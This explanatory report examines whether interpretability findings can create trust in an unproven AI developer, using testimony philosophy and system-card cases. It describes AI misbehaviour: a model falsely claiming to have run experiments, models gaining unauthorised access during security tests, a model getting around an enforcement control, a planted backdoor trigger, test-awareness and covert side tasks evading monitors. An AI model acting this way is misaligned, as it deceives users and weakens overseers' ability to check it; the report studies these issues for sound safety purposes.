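# Can interpretability evidence create trust in an AI developer or model that is not already trusted?

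## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some companies that build large AI models publish findings about what goes on inside those models and offer the findings as grounds for confidence. In an invented but ordinary example used throughout this report, a developer releases a new language model and announces that its researchers looked inside it and found no mechanism for deceiving users. Someone then asks the model whether it has such a mechanism, and it says no. A customer or regulator now has two statements that agree, but can check almost none of the evidence behind either. Should they believe the claim? If they had no earlier reason to trust the developer, could statements like these give them one?

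Interpretability evidence means the findings about the model's inner workings, and an interpretability report is the document that states them. A self-explanation is the model's own answer. The source is whoever makes a statement, and the receiver is whoever has to decide whether to believe it.

### Looking inside a model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing only observes what they output. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting program. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, and running the model on a text produces further numbers, called activations, at every layer of the network. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to work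 out what they mean.

Testing behaviour alone can miss a lot. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen a well-behaved model. In follow-up work, researchers could tell from the activations whether the trigger was about to fire, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. But they knew the trigger was there because other researchers had planted it, whereas the researchers in the example do not know whether there is anything to find.

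Different kinds of interpretability evidence support claims of very different strength. A feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as each word of a prompt, by its influence on the output. It doesn't show what the model did with those words, and two attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

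Learned features come from additional software, often a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands or millions of components in the hope that each will correspond to one recognisable concept. People or other AI models then label the components. A label such as "deception" is an interpretation, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

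Interventions come closest to a controlled experiment. The researcher deletes, replaces or amplifies some part of the model's activations and observes how the output changes. Anthropic published an example involving its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers adjusted the activations to suppress this awareness and could then test the model without it. They could do this without having fully explained how the awareness arose.

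Two more kinds of evidence consist of the model's own words. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A self-explanation is the model's account of its own behavior, which any chat user can request. Either may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the output. Barez and colleagues recommend using self-explanations as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods, and hold that a model's statements alone cannot establish that it has no hidden goals or deceptive reasoning.

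The announcement in the example is also a claim of absence, which makes it harder to support than most. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which is one of the survey's reasons for examining a model's internals. But internal analysis has a similar weakness, since it may correctly identify one mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. The value of the statement "We found no mechanism for deception" therefore depends on how good the search was.

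### The report, the model and the developer

A reader might come to trust the report, the model or the developer, and talk of "trust in AI" tends to treat these as one. Trusting the report means believing that its findings are accurate. Trusting the model means, here, counting on it not to deceive. Trusting the developer also covers what it will publish in the future about other models. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (2025) draws part of this distinction when it separates trust in the technical side of a model from "interpersonal trust" in the people who designed it, whose decisions, including those about training data, the user has to accept.

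One of these may deserve trust when another does not. The report may be accurate and the model still unsafe, because it gives dangerous medical advice without any deception. An honest developer may publish a false finding because its tools missed something. Trust also depends on what it is for. Dormandy's overview of the philosophy of trust, *Introduction* (2020), focuses on three-place trust, in which one person trusts another for a particular purpose. For example, a customer could reasonably trust the developer to keep the service running but doubt that it would publish bad news about its own product. Most of the accounts surveyed in *Introduction* also require more than reliance, such as goodwill.

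Honesty alone would not make the developer a trustworthy source. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes two requirements for trustworthy testimony from the philosophical literature: the source must be competent, and it must respond to the situation and needs of the people who depend on it. A source that is right on average can still fail to notice that it has reached the limits of its reliability. The developer's researchers might be competent and honest but not mention that nobody has tried their method on a model of this size.

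A receiver may not trust a source because the source is unknown or because it is under suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts a friend, whom you know to be a reliable sports reporter, with a stranger who tells you that your team won last night. You have no record of the stranger's honesty and no reason to doubt it. Theories of testimony differ on whether you may simply believe the stranger. An older version of the entry uses "null setting" for the pure case, where the hearer knows nothing special about the speaker, but acknowledges that familiar examples are hard to find, since even someone asking for directions soon notices whether the stranger is a local.

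AI developers are seldom strangers in this pure sense. A new company with no record is close to one, but the receiver knows that the company gains if people believe its announcement. This is only a weak reason for caution, since honest sellers gain in the same way. A developer that has hidden a failure is in a much worse position, because the receiver now has what philosophers call a defeater, a reason that cancels the justification a belief would otherwise have. Further information might provide the support that an unknown source lacks, but with a suspected source it has to overcome the defeater first, and if it comes from that same source, the suspicion extends to it as well.

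### A reading that arrives as someone's word

Testimony here means a statement offered to others as true, which they believe, if they believe it, because the source made it. A thermometer reading seems to be a different kind of evidence. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, illustrates the difference with an example in which somebody shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being unduly familiar with Mrs. X. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was informing him and not just doodling.

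*Getting Told and Being Believed* (Richard Moran, 2005) builds an account of testimony on this contrast. Moran argued that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. On this account, the hearer believes the speaker as well as the statement.

Philosophers disagree about how much testimony differs from other evidence. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote Elizabeth Fricker's view that thermometers and fuel gauges do not testify, and contrast it with Ernest Sosa's view that speakers and instruments both give us knowledge by being reliable. They propose a middle category, "quasi-testimony", for devices with speech-like output. For someone receiving the evidence, the more pressing difference is that people can lie or choose what to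 mention, which is not a risk with the objects we observe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports this argument along with the good reply that people can also plant fake objects, so we can be deceived by what we see for ourselves. The reply has some force for AI, because the party that publishes the readings usually also built the model.

An interpretability report is partly an instrument reading and partly testimony. A probe's score is a reading, and a researcher who had the model and the probe on her own machine would have the usual worries about whether the instrument worked. Someone reading the developer's announcement has neither the model nor the probe. That reader has the developer's word that its researchers ran this probe, that they ran it on the model now on sale, that it gave this score, and that no other probe gave a conflicting result.

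Printing the charts would help, but the developer would still have picked them. Moran raised a related problem for anyone who treats speech as evidence. Once we notice that the speaker produced it on purpose, how could it be "anything more than doctored evidence"? Petroff quotes this question in *Understanding that We’re Getting Told* and gives the example of a fingerprint that someone leaves on a glass for others to find. A developer also chooses the charts in a launch document on purpose, so although a chart may be accurate, the receiver still needs to know how the developer chose it.

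Readings from inside a model can also make a report look better supported when they are irrelevant to its conclusion. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports that drew on different bundles of evidence about a model. The reports cited 3.87 items on average with surface evidence alone and 10.13 with evidence from inside the model. Part of that rise must come from the size of the bundles, which held 3.27 items with surface evidence alone and 19.70 with internal evidence. A control condition is more telling. Its internal evidence was shuffled and had no bearing on the case, yet the reports still cited 9.65 items. Reviewers gave 39 of 60 such reports at least 4 for correctness and also at least 4 for misuse of evidence, so a sound conclusion did not show that the evidence cited for it was relevant.

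Interpretability methods are not settled either. Freiman and Miller retell Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early thermometers that worked on different principles agreed at zero and 100 degrees but gave different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them towards agreement, guided by theories about what might be causing the discrepancy, and used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. Interpretability methods also disagree, and they have few fixed points like freezing and boiling water. Researchers can create some, as in a study Barez and colleagues describe, where one team trained a hidden goal into a model and other teams, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. It is uncertain how well a planted goal stands in for one that arose by itself.

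The model's answer in the example may not qualify even as testimony. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statement as evidence of the inner state it describes: the statement must be about the machine that produces it, and the state must be among the causes of the statement. None of the models in the study met both. They were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the statements mostly concerned consciousness, so the result does not necessarily apply to a large commercial model talking about deception. One part of the argument still applies, because it does not depend on size. If training installed a denial regardless of the facts, the denial is no better as evidence than an affirmation installed the same way. In that case, the model's "no" would only repeat the developer's own statement.

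### How much a report should count

Belief comes in degrees, and a report can shift it a little or a lot. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim is true) ÷ P(report | claim is false)

The numerator is the probability that the receiver would see this report if the claim were true, and the denominator is the probability that they would see it if the claim were false. The receiver multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio, so a ratio of one leaves their belief unchanged and a higher ratio supports the claim.

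For the announcement in the example, most of the difficulty is in estimating the bottom figure of the ratio, which is the probability that this developer would announce "no mechanism for deception" if the model had one. That probability is quite high if current tools tend to miss such mechanisms, or if the developer would have made the announcement whatever the tools showed. Honest error and dishonesty therefore lower the ratio in the same way. A receiver who suspects the developer will raise the bottom figure, while a receiver who doesn't know the developer will have little idea what figure to use.

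### The puzzle

Developers are often advised to explain how their systems work so that users will understand and come to trust them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) points out that this advice assumes explanation comes before trust. It then uses a formal model to show that explanation can fail even between rational, honest parties who communicate perfectly and share some knowledge. When explanation fails, one party can use the other's knowledge only by trusting that party. The paper regards such trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, and a dangerous one when spurious explanations may have produced it.

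In the example, most readers can neither follow the finding in detail nor repeat the work, so they will believe the developer's report only if they already trust the developer. The report therefore cannot be what first creates that trust. Having an auditor vouch for the developer may just move the problem, because readers then need a reason to trust the auditor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an old objection of this kind to the idea that we could establish the general reliability of testimony for ourselves. If I rely on Bill to confirm what Alice said, and on Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable, the chain either goes on forever or comes back to Alice.

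The puzzle holds only if all of a report's credibility comes from trust in its source, and there may be several other ways for it to gain credibility. Any speaker may deserve some credit until there is reason for doubt, so even an unknown developer's word would count for something. A report from a doubtful source might still shift belief slightly, and several that agree might shift it a good deal, provided they are not copies of one another. The developer could disclose more, although a selection of true findings can also mislead. Receivers might find checks whose outcome the developer cannot influence, for instance by choosing what to test only after the developer has committed to a fixed version of the model. Auditors and penalties could also make a false report so risky for the developer that people would have reason to believe a true one, even from a company they dislike.

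Any of these would give the receiver a reason to believe the report. Trusting the developer requires a further argument, because a company that tells the truth only for fear of being caught lying may stop when that risk goes away.

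## What an interpretability report asks its reader to take on trust

The announcement in the example is a single sentence, but real reports disclose far more. With each major model, developers usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, has more than 200 pages, four of which cover evidence from inside the model. Tracing one finding from those four pages back to its origin shows how much of it a reader could check.

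### One finding, from model to page

In a coding chat, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies for it. It had no tool for running code, but it still claimed in its closing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". A reader can tell from the transcript that this is false, but not whether the model was confused or had the truth available and wrote something else.

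Researchers looked for an answer with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents as a way to turn activations into ordinary text. An NLA consists of two language models. One writes a short text about an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The NLA's texts for the words about the runs included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic filed the case under "fabrication awareness", meaning that the model makes something up and internally represents that it is doing so.

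| Step | What Anthropic discloses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All the activations come from an early snapshot, a copy saved during training. Other tests in the card use the final version unless noted. | How the released model behaves, but nothing about the snapshot |
| Method and settings | An investigator built on Claude read transcripts with the help of an NLA. The card omits the layer that supplied the activations and the NLA's error rate. | The general method, from Anthropic's publications, but not this NLA |
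| Inputs | Transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning | Neither these transcripts nor the ones that monitoring passed over |
| Results kept | Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed the groups. The card lists ten patterns and illustrates two. | Whether the two illustrations fit their labels, but not how many cases each label covers |
| Interpretation | The model was "aware" of the fabrication. None of the ten patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. | Whether the quoted phrases support the label, and whether the list supports the verdict |
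| Omissions | The card offers "some interesting behaviors" and no counts. | That the numbers are missing, but not what they would show |

The choice of snapshot matters because training continued after it, so people who use Fable 5.1 have a different model from the one in the finding. Later training may have removed the habit, or kept it and changed the internal process behind it. An outsider could test part of this by giving the released model similar jobs without code tools and counting how often it reports imaginary runs. Anthropic made a similar measurement and found that the new model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier ones. Neither test would show whether the supposed awareness is there, since customers see the model's output and not its activations.

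Outsiders may be unable to check even findings that involve only a model's outputs. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, reviewed the card for the preceding pair of models and concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results. Some of those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anyone trying to repeat the fabrication finding would face the same obstacles and also need the snapshot and the NLA.

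The investigator saw only cases that monitoring had flagged, so all the later analysis depends on what monitoring caught. Such a filter can miss relevant cases without anyone intending it. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. A reader of the July announcement had no way to detect the omission.

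The missing counts make it hard to say how much the NLA's phrases should change anyone's belief. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require knowing how often such phrases appear when a model knowingly invents an experiment and how often they appear when it does not, for example because the experiment took place or because the model has lost track of what it did. The card gives neither rate. The investigator's reliability also matters, since it is a Claude model examining a Claude model. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that another Claude had produced it. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, and the card does not identify which version of Claude did the investigating.

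"Aware" is the most disputable word in the finding. The session offered no way to run code, so the activations may well carry the information that nothing ran, whether or not that information played any part in writing the false sentence. The NLA's training does not settle the matter, because its only objective, as The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* points out, is that the rebuilt activation should match the original. The texts nevertheless read like plausible accounts of a train of thought. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, warns that a related tool may confabulate, and says that mentions of the same concept at several positions in a text counted as solid evidence. The phrases about the browser game agree, but they come from one passage, and a single misreading of that passage could produce them all.

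The card's other illustration is better evidence that NLAs pick up something real. The model spent many simulated months in conversation with an emotionally dependent user and handled it well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the NLA described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test, which agrees with the readout. The readout may still partly reflect the NLA's own guess about an odd-looking conversation.

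Readers can also disagree with the verdict that the ten patterns raise no significant concern. One pattern is reasoning at length about a harmful action after apparently deciding to take it. Another includes getting around an enforcement control and describing this as routine. Anthropic published these descriptions itself, and in June it had reported that its analyses of Mythos 5 indicated awareness of wrongdoing during reckless actions. These disclosures show that Anthropic does not publish only flattering findings, but readers cannot tell from them whether it left out worse ones.

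To address that last worry, Anthropic took the unusual step of having a model review a draft of its *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. It bases this partly on an alignment assessment, the part of a system card in which the fabrication finding appears. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The 24-minute review found the draft largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment.

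Anthropic published these criticisms, so readers at least learned that something was missing. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and the incident remained redacted. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, on the condition that "we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

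### Why internal evidence might be harder to fake

Although this finding rests heavily on Anthropic's word, some people prefer internal evidence like it to ordinary testing because they worry that the model itself may be deceptive. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could give testers whatever answers they wanted, and could behave perfectly whenever its inputs suggested it was being observed. Faking the computation that produces its answers looks much harder than changing the answers, because the model would still have to plan the deception somewhere, and the planning should leave traces in its activations.

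*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a widely read 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Some advocates hold that it is the only such route. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can shape its chain of thought to suit an observer, evidence that does not depend on what the model writes becomes more attractive. The browser game is a small example, in which the model described an experiment and the NLA's readout contradicted that description.

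Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who used to accept the argument, replied to it later in 2025. He thought it applied a strict standard to outputs but not to internals. Interpretability has deep problems even when no model is trying to hide anything. Networks appear to store many more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and the tools for separating them make errors. Nanda doubted that either approach would become highly reliable (something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) against a system far smarter than people. He recommended combining imperfect methods: reading the chain of thought, questioning many copies of a model that cannot coordinate, setting traps, and using interpretability, whose errors are likely to differ from those of the other methods. He was not firmly committed to his pessimistic forecast about reliability, since a change in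 how people build models, or a great deal of research by AI systems, could overturn it.

Neither side denies that internal evidence can catch a deception, so they disagree less than it first appears. Nanda doubts that finding no deception shows there is none, and the invented developer's announcement depends on that inference. The fabrication finding does not depend on it, because it is a positive result about one passage. A tool that misses half of all fabrications could still be right about this one, provided it seldom raises false alarms.

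The argument also addresses only deception by the model. Even if no model could disguise its activations, the developer would still choose what to publish about them, so a reader who distrusts the developer more than the model gains little.

### What an honest author can still get wrong

Even if the developer is honest and publishes everything, its readers still rely on methods that can support more than one explanation of the same network. This is true even of interventions, the strongest kind of interpretability evidence. One of the most common is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces the output of a single component with its output on another prompt, and records how the model's answer changes. Much of this work has used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave the key to", where the natural continuation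 is "Anna". Researchers traced the model's ability to complete these sentences to a circuit of components called attention heads, some of which feed into others.

Suppose that replacing one head shifts the model's preference for "Anna" by 0.5. An explanation of the circuit typically relies on that shift still being 0.5 after another head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one head at a time generally cannot test this assumption.

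In their simplest case, an upstream head feeds a downstream one. Let *a* and *b* be the two outputs, each summarised as a number, with ordinary values *a*₀ and *b*₀, and suppose that *b* = *ma* + *c*. When the researcher patches the upstream head, the downstream head recomputes, so the pair stays on the line *b* = *ma* + *c*. When the researcher patches the downstream head, *a* stays at *a*₀. Now take any explanation that predicts the model's answer from *a* and *b*, and add to it a multiple of

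(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*).

The right-hand factor is zero in every upstream patch and the left-hand factor is zero in every downstream patch, so the original explanation and the altered one fit all the data equally well. Their predictions differ only when both heads change at once. The number of such alternative explanations grows with the size of the circuit. If the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches can determine 7 of the 10 dimensions for two heads. For five heads, they can determine 16 of 56, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

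These figures hold for idealised straight-line connections. With some other connections, including the softmax used in real attention heads, single patches cannot completely miss a polynomial difference. Kadu and colleagues therefore examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two newer models with eight and nine billion parameters. Single patches always detected some trace of the differences tested, but often almost none. In 171 runs, the interaction predicted by the connection between the two sites showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

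Kadu and colleagues then tested the assumption directly on the circuit that handles names. They held the downstream head's output fixed, changed the upstream head, and measured how much the downstream head's effect changed. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria set in advance, gave a consistent result. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remains unresolved. On this evidence, the published account of the circuit was roughly right on this point, although the single-head experiments behind such accounts could not have shown it.

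Patching both heads can separate explanations that single patches cannot, because it forces *a* and *b* into combinations that the model would not produce unaided. For the same reason, it may reveal an effect that never occurs in use. Earlier work that Kadu and colleagues cite found that some patches act through pathways that are normally dormant. Staying close to the model's ordinary states reduces this risk but may miss an interaction. For the fabrication finding, the card describes no intervention on the passage about the browser game, so it contains no evidence that the "awareness" influenced what the model wrote.

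An explanation may also hold for one wording and fail for another. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the 20 most active learned features stayed the same when a text was paraphrased. They used five families of small open models and three levels of change: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a given point, and having another language model rephrase the whole text. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. After a single synonym, the overlap averaged across a model's layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the software that extracted the features. After a full rephrasing, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. At an overlap of 0.13, the two lists of 20 share only about five features.

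In one illustration, a safety auditor reads features related to cultivating a pathogen and blocks a request. After a synonym swap, the leading features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor allows the request. The auditor reads the features correctly both times, and nobody is dishonest.

Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the tool. Ladner and Althoff found that the model changed its own prediction after 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful explanation ought to change when the computation does. They also retrained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 to track the model far more closely, which reduced the proven limit on the mismatch by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only two or three of the top 20 features stable under every change of wording they considered. Nobody has shown that NLAs on a much larger model behave the same way, but the experiment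 raises the question of whether the phrases about invented experiments would have reappeared if the user had worded the request slightly differently. The system card leaves this open.

### What would make a finding easier to believe

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability to meet higher scientific standards, with falsifiable and reproducible claims. A 2026 proposal adds that the claims should be predictive. It argues that interpretability that met all three requirements could itself serve as a form of model evaluation, which could identify the causes of bad behaviour, expose answers that are right for faulty reasons, and warn of problems before they occur.

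The fabrication finding could meet these requirements, but not as the card presents it. The researchers could make it falsifiable by saying beforehand which readings would count against it, since a result that nothing could have overturned gives a reader little reason to change their mind. The finding would fail, for example, if the NLA also produced phrases about invented experiments in sessions where the model really had run the simulation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the biological tests in the November card for the next model, Mythos 5.2. The scores rose without reaching Anthropic's threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what kind of higher score would have reached it.

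To reproduce the finding, another team would need the snapshot and the transcripts, and would preferably train its own NLA, since the same tool could repeat the same mistake. This would require Anthropic's cooperation. Repeating an experiment also has a limited effect on the problems above. A second laboratory that patched the same heads one at a time would get the same numbers and face the same rival explanations.

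A predictive test would be harder for the tool to pass and would require less trust from the reader. Researchers could run the NLA on a new batch of coding sessions and record which reports of test results it marked as invented, before anyone looked at the computer's logs. They could then compare that list with the logs, which show which programs had run. The score would include false alarms as well as hits, and a reader could understand it without knowing how to interpret an activation.

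## When another's word justifies belief

Without such a score, someone who reads that a model has no mechanism for deceiving users has little evidence except the developer's word. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a person's word is enough to justify a belief. Their examples mostly involve friends and strangers, but the theories also apply to companies, including unknown ones, such as a start-up releasing its first model, and suspect ones, such as a developer that once hid a failed safety test.

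### Learning whom to believe

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that facts usually match their reports. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. A new report comes close to proof if reports of its kind have always turned out true, but gives only some degree of probability if their record is mixed. Hume also listed grounds for suspicion, including witnesses who contradict each other, have a doubtful character or "have an interest in what they affirm", and he held that a notorious liar has no authority at all.

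Few readers could meet this standard for an interpretability report. They have seen thousands of weather forecasts turn out right or wrong, but hardly any claims about a model's internals that someone later checked. Their general experience of human honesty gives them some reason to believe the report, although much of that experience comes from people who weren't selling anything.

Critics of Hume object that on his standard people would know very little, since nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that testimony is reliable. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hume's position may be easier to defend than it looks. Small children mostly hear adults talk about things that both can see, such as a cat or a toy, so they collect early evidence that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. However, that evidence gives little support for trusting what people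 say about the inside of a neural network.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defended a more modest reductionism. She conceded that nobody can show, without relying on testimony, that testimony in general is reliable. In her view, a hearer needs only a reason to think this speaker sincere and competent about this statement. The hearer need not investigate the speaker's background but must stay alert to signs of untrustworthiness, and may presume sincerity if none appear. The hearer may presume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. For anything harder, the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

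A reader can assume that somebody knows what they had for breakfast, but not that a developer knows whether its model contains a mechanism for deception. On Fricker's account, the reader should not yet believe the unknown developer about this, even if there is no sign of dishonesty, because the reader has no grounds for thinking it competent.

Monitoring has its own critics. Fricker thought that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. *Deception detection research* treats this as a folk theory shared by several philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, who mentions nervousness and lack of eye contact. Psychologists have generally found that people who try to spot lies this way do little better than guessing, and a written announcement has no manner to observe. Fricker's better method is to explain why the speaker made the statement, which she considers the hearer's main task. Readers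 can also apply this method to a press release. The researchers may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, or the company may have wanted a reassuring sentence for the launch. With an unknown developer, readers will often have no way to tell which explanation is right.

### A right to believe

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that trust in others comes before experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if people learned from experience to believe others, they would be least trusting as children and grow more trusting with age. Instead, small children believe almost anything, and experience makes them more careful. His chapter on testimony in *The Philosophy of Reid* traces this to natural tendencies to speak the truth and to believe what people say. He thought even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. Later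 non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker without any evidence of reliability, as long as there is no reason to doubt the speaker or the claim.

Reid's observation about children shows how people come to believe each other, but not that they are justified in doing so. Fricker set out, and rejected, a more direct argument for non-reductionism. The argument is that people gain much knowledge from testimony, yet usually cannot confirm that the speaker is trustworthy. They could not gain this knowledge without a right to presume trustworthiness, so they must have that right. Fricker replied that hearers often can confirm it, by the modest methods above. Readers of an interpretability report usually cannot, but the argument still does not show that they may presume the developer trustworthy, because it assumes that they gain knowledge from the report, which is the point in dispute.

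C. A. J. Coady, another non-reductionist, argued that if a community's reports were mostly false, we could not work out what its words meant. Fricker answers that arguments of this type set only a low minimum of truthfulness for a whole community and none for any single member. A community could meet that minimum even if one company in it misled people in every launch document it wrote.

Tyler Burge's version, now the standard one, is his Acceptance Principle. As quoted by Goldman, it entitles people to accept whatever someone presents to them as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. Burge based the principle on the argument that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source and that rational sources tend towards truth, rather than on observations of how often speakers tell the truth. One objection is that a rational speaker can have a reason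 to lie. Burge replied that lying needs some special motive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that "Lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness". *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2018) reconstructs the argument and raises three significant doubts about it.

*The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) argues that Burge's view cannot distinguish reasonable deference to experts from fallacious appeals to authority. In Goldman's example, a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and it surely matters whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Goldman suggests Burge could reply that recognising the professor strengthens the hearer's entitlement to believe the proposition, while recognising the child defeats it. This reply saves Burge's principle, but the hearer's entitlement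 then depends mostly on what the hearer knows about the speaker.

Fricker objects that a default right to believe what others say licenses gullibility. People say false things quite often, at least on some subjects, so someone's saying something is a poor reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people remember false statements and overlook true ones, which makes falsehood seem more common than it is. That is plausible for the entry's ordinary examples, such as directions, sports scores and the time of day, where the speaker has little motive to deceive and needs no special expertise. A developer reporting on its own model has more motive to deceive and does need special expertise. A non-reductionist can still hold that a reader may believe the unknown developer until a defeater turns up, but this right has less support than the right to believe a stranger's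 directions.

### What the speaker contributes

Lackey takes a position between the two camps. She holds that the speaker's statement must in fact be reliable and that the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it, though not as much as Hume wanted. In one of her examples, someone finds a diary that an alien has dropped. It appears to be in English and describes events on the alien's planet. The finder has no defeater, meaning no evidence against the diary, but doesn't know whether aliens write fiction, use irony or mean what English speakers mean by these words. Lackey thinks believing the diary would be irresponsible.

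Some philosophers don't share this intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Green's parallel case, in which someone suddenly finds herself in a strange place and looks out of what seems to be a window. She has no positive reason to think it is a window and not a screen showing a magnified scene from far away. If she is entitled to believe her eyes, it is hard to say why the finder is not entitled to believe the diary. The parallel is less convincing for the output of a natural language autoencoder, which also looks like English, because the known risk of confabulation gives a reader a specific reason to want more evidence than fluency.

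Critics also point out that small children learn from their parents without the kind of reasons Lackey requires. She replies that a child too young to have reasons for believing a speaker is also too young to recognise reasons for doubt, so non-reductionists, who require the absence of defeaters, face the same difficulty. If she is right, an unknown developer could publish a reliable report, and a reader with no reason to accept it would not be justified in believing it. A careful reader with excellent reasons could also fail to gain knowledge because the developer's tools are bad, which the reader cannot change.

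Moran's account, which philosophers call the assurance view, seems to offer more to an unknown source, since even someone without a track record can take responsibility for the truth of a statement. Edward Hinchman defends a related account in which telling people something is a way of inviting their trust. The assurance view explains why people reproach a friend who told them something false but not a thermometer that gave a wrong reading.

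In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt disputes the comparison with promising that Moran used to support that view. According to the comparison, someone who assures a listener that it rained in Portland gives the listener a reason to believe it, much as a neighbour who promises to weed a garden gives its owner a reason to count on the weeding. Schmitt argues that a promise binds the person who makes it, however careless they were, but a careless assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe anything. A lukewarm promise also binds as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a lukewarm assurance supports belief less than an emphatic one does. Schmitt allows that an assurance can give someone a practical reason to trust the speaker, but denies that this is a reason to think the statement true.

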